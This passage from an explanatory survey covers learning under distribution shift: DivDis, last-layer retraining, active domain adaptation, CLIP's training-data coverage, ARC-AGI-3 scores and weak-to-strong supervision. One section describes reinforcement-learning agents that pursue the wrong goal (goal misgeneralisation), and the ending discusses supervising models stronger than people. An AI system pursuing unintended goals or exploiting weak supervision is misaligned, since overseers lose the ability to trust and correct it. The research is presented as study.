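In another kind of experiment, researchers hold the source data fixed, give the learner a few target labels, and measure how much its accuracy improves. Most of the experiments below date from 2020 to 2022, and their networks are small by current standards.

Two of these experiments use Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with photographs of places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, so a network can do well by using the background alone. Researchers usually report *worst-group accuracy*, the network's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it classifies least accurately.

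### Choosing between rules that fit the source

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, removed every training image with a mismatched background. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background then fit the source equally well, as in the example of cows and camels. Their method, DivDis, has two stages:

1. Train one network with two output layers, called heads. Both heads must fit the source labels, but their predictions on unlabelled target images must be as close as possible to statistically independent.
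2. Request labels for the 16 target images on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets more of them right.

The first stage asks for independence because two heads that always gave opposite answers would disagree everywhere while using the same feature.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. In each dataset, a misleading feature predicts the source labels perfectly.

| Task | Misleading feature | Ordinary training | DivDis, 16 target labels |
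|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open or not | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| How two sentences are related | Words such as "no" and "never" | 22.8% | 71.5% |

These gains aren't all due to the labels, because ordinary training also lacked the unlabelled target images. In a fairer comparison, where every method got some target labels, DivDis with 4 labels beat two simpler methods with 128 on the birds and the faces. One of the simpler methods added the labelled images to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer.

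The labels helped so much because the heads had learned different rules. When Lee and colleagues used target labels to choose between two independently trained networks, worst-group accuracy on the birds was only 36.0%. Researchers also can't use target labels to select a rule that no head has learned. Lee and colleagues trained four heads on images containing four small pictures, each of which predicted the label. For the hardest picture, the best head scored 53.4%, barely above guessing, although a network trained directly on that picture reached 68.7%.

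Gains were smaller on medical images in which the problem occurred naturally. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors insert to treat it, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Among patients without a drain, the chance that the classifier ranked an ill patient above a healthy one rose only from 71.7% to 73.7%. On the tumour slides from WILDS, DivDis reached 90.4%, slightly below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues' best method achieved with no target labels.

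### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network on the source as usual, then replace its last layer with a new one fitted on a small labelled set in which every combination of label and misleading feature is equally common.

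They compared last-layer retraining with Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the combinations it gets wrong. Group DRO needs a label for the misleading feature of every training example, whereas last-layer retraining needs these labels only for the small set. The figures are again worst-group accuracies, but here the source contains some examples that break the correlation.

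| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour in photographs of celebrities | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| How two sentences are related | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

For Waterbirds, each balanced set had about 500 images. Kirichenko and colleagues drew ten such sets from a larger labelled collection and averaged the resulting weights, so the total number of labels was somewhat higher. Retraining also lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% when the four groups of birds were weighted by how common they were in training, because the background is informative at those proportions.

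Retraining only the last layer works because the earlier layers had already learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images whose backgrounds always matched the type of bird, and its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%. The fault was mostly in the weights of the last layer, which a few hundred examples can correct.

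Much of that knowledge came from ImageNet, a large, separate collection of labelled photographs on which the network was first trained. Without this pretraining, last-layer retraining reached 53.9% on Waterbirds. With pretraining but no training on the Waterbirds source images, it reached 88.7%, so the source accounted for only about four points of the final 92.9%. For the celebrity photographs, which have a far larger source set, training on the source mattered more than pretraining. Accuracy was 85.0% without ImageNet and 73.1% without the source.

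### Chosen labels against random ones

*Active domain adaptation* starts with a network trained on the source and lets the learner choose which target inputs to have labelled. The natural baseline is to label the same number of target inputs chosen at random. *Active Domain Adaptation via Clustering Uncertainty-weighted Embeddings* (Prabhu, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison on DomainNet, which has images of 345 categories of object in styles such as photographs, clip art and quick drawings.

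CLUE groups target images by their features, giving more weight to images on which the network is uncertain, and then requests a label for the image nearest the centre of each group. The experiments compared CLUE with several existing methods, including one that picks the most uncertain images and one that spreads its choices as widely as possible. The table gives average target accuracy over four pairs of styles, after further training on the labelled target images.

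| Choice of images | 1,000 labels | 2,000 labels | 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.5% | 42.9% | 47.5% |
| Most uncertain | 38.1% | 41.3% | 46.4% |
| Most widely spread | 38.4% | 41.3% | 45.6% |
| CLUE | 40.7% | 44.3% | 48.6% |

Without target labels, the average accuracy was about 29.4%. A thousand random labels added about 10 points, and choosing them with CLUE added 1.2 more. By rough interpolation, 2,000 labels chosen by CLUE gave the same accuracy as about 2,600 random ones. Prabhu and colleagues gained more by also using the source data and the unlabelled target images in the second round of training, which raised accuracy with 2,000 random labels from 42.9% to 45.7%.

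Choosing images only by uncertainty or only for variety did worse than choosing at random. A network's confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar data, and the images it is most uncertain about are often near-duplicates or unusual images. Images chosen only for variety may come from parts of the target that the network already handles well.

On an easier task, adapting from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits, CLUE scored 83.9% with 30 labels, against 77.7% for random choice. With 150 labels, random choice was slightly better, at 95.2% against 94.5%.

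### Measured gains and worst-case rates

When source data can't distinguish a good rule from a bad one, the minimax rate for noisy labels depends only on the target sample and is of order √(d/n_Q), where d is the VC dimension of the class of rules and n_Q is the number of target labels. For linear rules on the 2,048 features of the Waterbirds network, d = 2,049. With 500 target labels the formula gives about 2, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1, yet DivDis succeeded with 16 labels.

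The reason is that DivDis doesn't use its target labels to search the whole class. Lee and colleagues show that the number of random target labels sufficient to pick the best of N heads, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

2 · ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the difference in target error between the best head and the next best. With two heads, a difference of 30 percentage points and 95% confidence, this is 98 labels. Labels on images where the heads disagree are worth more. If the better head is right on 80% of such images, a majority of 16 labels identifies it more than 99% of the time.

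The same formula shows why a few labels don't help in the hard cases behind the theorems. In Dwork and colleagues' construction, the good feature beats a vast number of others by only four percentage points on the target. With a million candidates, the formula gives about 22,000 labels, up from 98. The larger number of candidates accounts for only a factor of four in that increase, and the rest comes from the small difference between the good feature and the others. Rules based on birds and rules based on backgrounds differ enormously on the target, so a few labels are enough to choose between them.

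This explanation fits last-layer retraining less well, because last-layer retraining doesn't choose from a short list of candidates. Kirichenko and colleagues used a penalty that pushes most of the 2,048 weights to zero, but worst-group accuracy on the birds was still 87.7% without it. A more likely explanation is that the earlier layers had already separated the two kinds of bird, so many settings of the weights would have worked. The minimax rate must also cover labellings that the features separate badly.

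The digit experiment is closer to the theory. When the examples to label were chosen at random, the target error was 22.3% with 30 labels, 11.8% with 60 and 4.8% with 150. In all three cases, the error multiplied by the number of labels is about 7, which is consistent with error proportional to 1/n_Q, the rate for labels with very little noise. However, three points on one pair of datasets are weak evidence. In a similar test on photographs of office objects, five times as many labels reduced the error only from 45.7% to 32.5%.

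Query theory fits these results less well. In the threshold example, the advantage of choosing which examples to label grows as the required error shrinks, but on the digits it disappeared. A halving search works because the learner knows exactly which thresholds remain possible. With a deep network, the learner doesn't have this information, so CLUE has to rely on the network's uncertainty.

### Moving the coin

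*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Goal misgeneralisation*, a term Rohin Shah suggested, means an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 generated levels and could still avoid enemies and obstacles after the researchers moved the coin.

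Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced the problem, and a larger share reduced it further. This experiment varies the training data, so it doesn't measure the value of a small label budget. The agent received rewards in those 2,000 levels throughout a training run of 200 million steps.

Success rates in this game need a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin often hits it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on *CoinRun* levels with the coin always at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a simple policy that only moved or jumped to the right.

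They then tried a method similar in spirit to DivDis. It used unlabelled images from 50 test levels to construct two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. An agent that pursued both goals got the coin in 65.4% of levels. A person then made one binary choice, picking the correct goal from two example images, and further training on that goal raised the figure to 71.7%. The company that owns the proprietary method ran the test.

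How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that if the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of a training level, the agent learned to find it wherever it was. In a maze where the reward was cheese in one corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large.

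*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. Standard training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the three maze games, and about 1% in the third.

They also prove that a small share may not help. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α in average reward. If training can end with any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, it can end with this one whenever α is at most ε. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Which goal the agent learns then depends on the training method and on which goal is easier to learn.

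One remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent with the wrong goal does badly on the levels that distinguish that goal from the right one, so even if these levels are rare at first, they soon become common in training. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the best possible score exactly, agents trained with their most flexible version of this method learned the right goal in all three games, even when only 0.001% of the original levels distinguished the goals.

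In practice, a developer usually has to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own attempts. In the most complex game, where the agent collects keys to open chests, it rarely scored highly by chance on the distinguishing levels, so the estimates were misleading and the same flexible method did worse than standard training.

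## Large pretrained models on new tasks

The networks in those experiments learned mainly from datasets that researchers had assembled for the task. A large pretrained model first learns from a corpus that covers much of the web, and can then attempt a task without examples from the user. The usual example in image recognition is CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model. It learned from 400 million captioned images to turn an image and a matching text into similar lists of numbers. To classify an image, the user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each category, and CLIP picks the phrase whose numbers are closest to the image's.

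CLIP recognises drawings far better than earlier networks did, although it had no training set made for that purpose. This is consistent with the impossibility proofs, which concern worst cases and assume that the labelled data don't determine the target labels. A drawing of a dog with the caption "dog" is a labelled example from the target. If the training corpus contains many such examples, recognising drawings is close to an ordinary learning problem, as the running example would be if the source included labelled points between 1 and 2.

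### Removing the target from the corpus

Researchers can test this explanation by deleting images from a public corpus and retraining CLIP. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first looked for near copies of the test images in LAION, a public collection of captioned images. The test images were sketches of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, while ImageNet's training photographs contained near-duplicates of 0.04%.

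"Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?" tests whether CLIP classifies sketches well because its training data contains near copies of the test images. The study trained CLIP on 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet, then retrained it without the 8.3 million images that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet image did. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%, so near copies explain little of CLIP's advantage.

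However, the deletions left many other drawings in the corpus. For example, if a test image was a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats could stay. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and used them to train classifiers that sorted the rest. They found that renditions made up at least 6.4% of the most heavily pruned corpus from the earlier study.

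They then trained CLIP on several corpora of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

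When CLIP was trained without renditions, such as drawings and paintings, it lost more than half its accuracy on them but none on photographs. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding more photographs didn't close the gap. The filter that selected the photographs was tuned to be right about 98% of the time, so around a million images in the larger set could be something else, and the true loss may be slightly larger.

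But 17.8% is still far above the 1% or less expected from guessing, so CLIP learns something about drawings from photographs alone. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a model trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Much, but not all, of CLIP's success with drawings therefore comes from having drawings in its training data.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied coverage of subjects instead of styles. For each of 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, they counted the images in each pretraining corpus that showed the concept and had a caption mentioning it. Across ten CLIP models, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of this count. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds ten points, then going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about ten more.

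The pattern held when the 50 million images most similar to the test sets were removed. It is still a correlation, and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. For example, a particular model of aircraft is both rarer than a dog and harder to tell apart from similar aircraft. The controlled experiment with renditions is stronger evidence that coverage itself matters.

### When pretraining has not learned the label

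A model may not have learned what an image shows, even if the image was in its pretraining corpus. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) measures this by comparing CLIP's embedding of each test image with its embedding of the correct label, before any further training. It calls images with high similarity well aligned and those with low similarity poorly aligned. It then trains CLIP further on the source domains of five DomainBed datasets and scores the two groups separately.

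| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with no further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary training on the sources | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Best single specialised method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes target labels | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary training on the source domains makes CLIP worse on the images it already handled well and doesn't improve it on the rest. The best specialised method does better on both, partly because it keeps the model close to its pretrained state. Target labels raise that method's accuracy by about 6 points on well-aligned images and 19 on poorly aligned ones, so they help most where pretraining has failed. On poorly aligned photographs from wildlife cameras, no method without target labels reached 25%, while the model with target labels scored 83.2%.

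The split somewhat exaggerates the effect of pretraining. The score uses the true label, so an image that CLIP gets wrong is likely to land in the poorly aligned group. Images in that group are also inherently harder. Even with target labels, accuracy on them is 15 points lower, more than half the 28-point gap for the best specialised method. Many show the labelled object small in a crowded scene. Some have wrong labels, although Teterwak and colleagues discarded the range of scores where errors were most common.

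In the same comparison, after further training, a test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the corpus predicted accuracy much less well than its alignment did. When they split the PACS images by similarity instead of alignment, accuracy was 97.2% on one group and 95.6% on the other. A near copy of a test image in the corpus may have a caption that has nothing to do with the category, such as an advertisement for the website it came from.

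### New games with no instructions

Studies of this kind need a public training corpus, and the companies with the strongest models don't publish theirs. The alternative is to build tasks that did not exist when the model was trained. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, did this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a collection of small games on a grid of coloured cells. It avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects and the rules of existing video games. It published 25 games and kept another 110 private, which it deliberately made unlike the public ones.

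A model is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so it has to infer what each action does and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them completed all of it the first time they saw it.

The score depends on how many actions the model takes. Up to a cap, the score for a completed level is

(actions taken by a typical successful person ÷ actions taken by the model)²

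A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4% and is then cut off. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the first level is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a model that clears only the first level of every game, at the slowest permitted pace, scores 0.27%. The best model scored 0.5% at the launch in March 2026. A model can score that low and still clear some of the easy opening levels.

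Scores rose very quickly after that. ARC Prize's *Results* lists models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scoring above 97% by November. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compresses long histories.

| Date, 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
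| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about three times as high |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July comparison comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official setup had been discarding the model's reasoning after every action. The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's two November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

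These models succeed on unfamiliar tasks, but with plenty of information from the target. According to ARC Prize's technical documentation page *Execute simple action 3*, the game returns one or more new pictures of the grid after every action. It also reports whether the game is still running, won or lost, how many levels the player has completed and how many it needs. Each picture is in effect a label, because it shows the correct result of taking that action in that situation. Completing a level also gives the player an example of a win. The first level is easy for this reason, and the designers describe it as a tutorial.

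Of the kinds of access set out at the start, the player has label queries, which it chooses while it is being scored. The impossibility proofs concern learners that receive no answers to such queries. Mistakes were also permanent in "Heaven or Hell", whereas ARC Prize lets the player reset a lost game and try again, which takes some extra actions.

The difference between the two setups supports this reading. Both give the model the same feedback, but the adapted one keeps more of the model's reasoning about it, and GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on it. The benchmark measures how little target information a player needs. On the adapted setup, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote compact notes on the rules of each game and used them to plan.

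Coverage could still explain part of the rise. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles in the style of a benchmark, then train on the solutions until hidden puzzles of that style are mostly familiar. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs that earlier ARC puzzles had got into training data. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own code for colours, which nobody had given it. The hidden games make this kind of preparation harder, because the public games reveal few of their rules. But models may still have trained on many invented games of the same general type, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to find out.

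Skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle also doesn't guarantee skill at another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored similarly on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, where the puzzles are still pictures (83.9% and 81.7%), but very differently on the games (72.4% and 2.6%). ARC Prize doesn't separate the two setups in this list, so part of the difference may come from memory. Unlike most real tasks, the games are deterministic and have a definite end.

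### Tasks that people cannot label

Some tasks provide labels automatically, as when a game's software records that the player has won. For other tasks, nobody may be able to say whether a long scientific argument is sound or whether a large program contains a subtle flaw. A machine can sometimes supply the missing label, as when a proof checker verifies a proof that few people could follow. Tasks are harder when neither people nor programs can reliably mark the answers, because target labels are then unavailable.

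One approach is to train a model on questions that people can answer and hope that it applies the same standard to harder ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this *easy-to-hard generalisation* with language models of up to 70 billion parameters, on questions ranging from primary-school science to university-level subjects. They gave the same model either easy or hard questions with correct answers, then tested it on hard questions. Easy examples usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples did.

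This is a real shift between training and test, but the model's pretraining data probably included a great deal of university-level science. The easy examples may have helped the model learn what kind of answer to give and use knowledge it already had. Retraining only the last layer of the Waterbirds network worked for a similar reason.

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* changes the labels instead of the questions. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. They put a small model in the place of the people:

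1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels.
2. Have it label a fresh set of questions, mistakes included.
3. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
4. Train a second copy of the large model on the correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

They report the share of the gap that the student closes:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

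If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only reproduced its supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns et al., 2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's level. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Adding a training term that rewards the stronger model for trusting its own confident answers over the supervisor's raised this to nearly 80%. On predicting which of two replies a person would prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots, the stronger model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap without special methods. On chess puzzles, models trained by the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of it.

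Whether a student can outperform its supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of questions. If its mistakes are scattered at random, no simple rule predicts them, and a student that answers correctly agrees with the labels about as often as any simple rule could. If all the mistakes fall on one recognisable kind of question, a student that learns to predict the supervisor agrees with every label, while one that answers correctly agrees with only 80%. More labels then strengthen the evidence for imitating the supervisor, because the labels don't distinguish this case from one in which the supervisor is always right.

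*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that needs no outside labels. A model searches for answers to many questions at once, such that each answer is easy to predict from the others and none contradict. For checking school mathematics and recognising common misconceptions, training on these answers worked about as well as training on correct labels. In guessing an author's gender from a piece of writing, the method was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for people.

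As the theory would predict, the model does no better than chance when the "correct" answer is an arbitrary preference, such as liking poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the questions points to that preference over any other. The search finds whichever distinction pretraining made most prominent. In mathematics, this is usually the distinction between right and wrong answers. Nobody knows how often the search would find that distinction on questions beyond human understanding, where what a person would believe might be just as prominent as what is true.

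All of these studies use tasks with known answers, which the researchers hide from the student. They need the answers to measure the student's accuracy and to train the copy that shows how well it could have done. But people have already managed to label these tasks, which makes them easier than the real problem in ways that Burns and colleagues point out. Pretraining data probably contain many human answers to similar questions, whereas there may be none for a task beyond human ability. Future models may also be very good at predicting human mistakes, having read so much human writing, and could learn to reproduce them more easily than a student reproduces a small model's mistakes.

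UK AISI lists as open questions when such methods work, how large the remaining errors are, and whether an adversary could exploit them. Researchers can use a high score on hidden labels to answer these questions only for the task they scored. To extend the answers to a task that nobody can score, they must assume that the student will treat the two tasks alike. They would usually test that assumption with a random sample of target labels, which they don't have in this setting.
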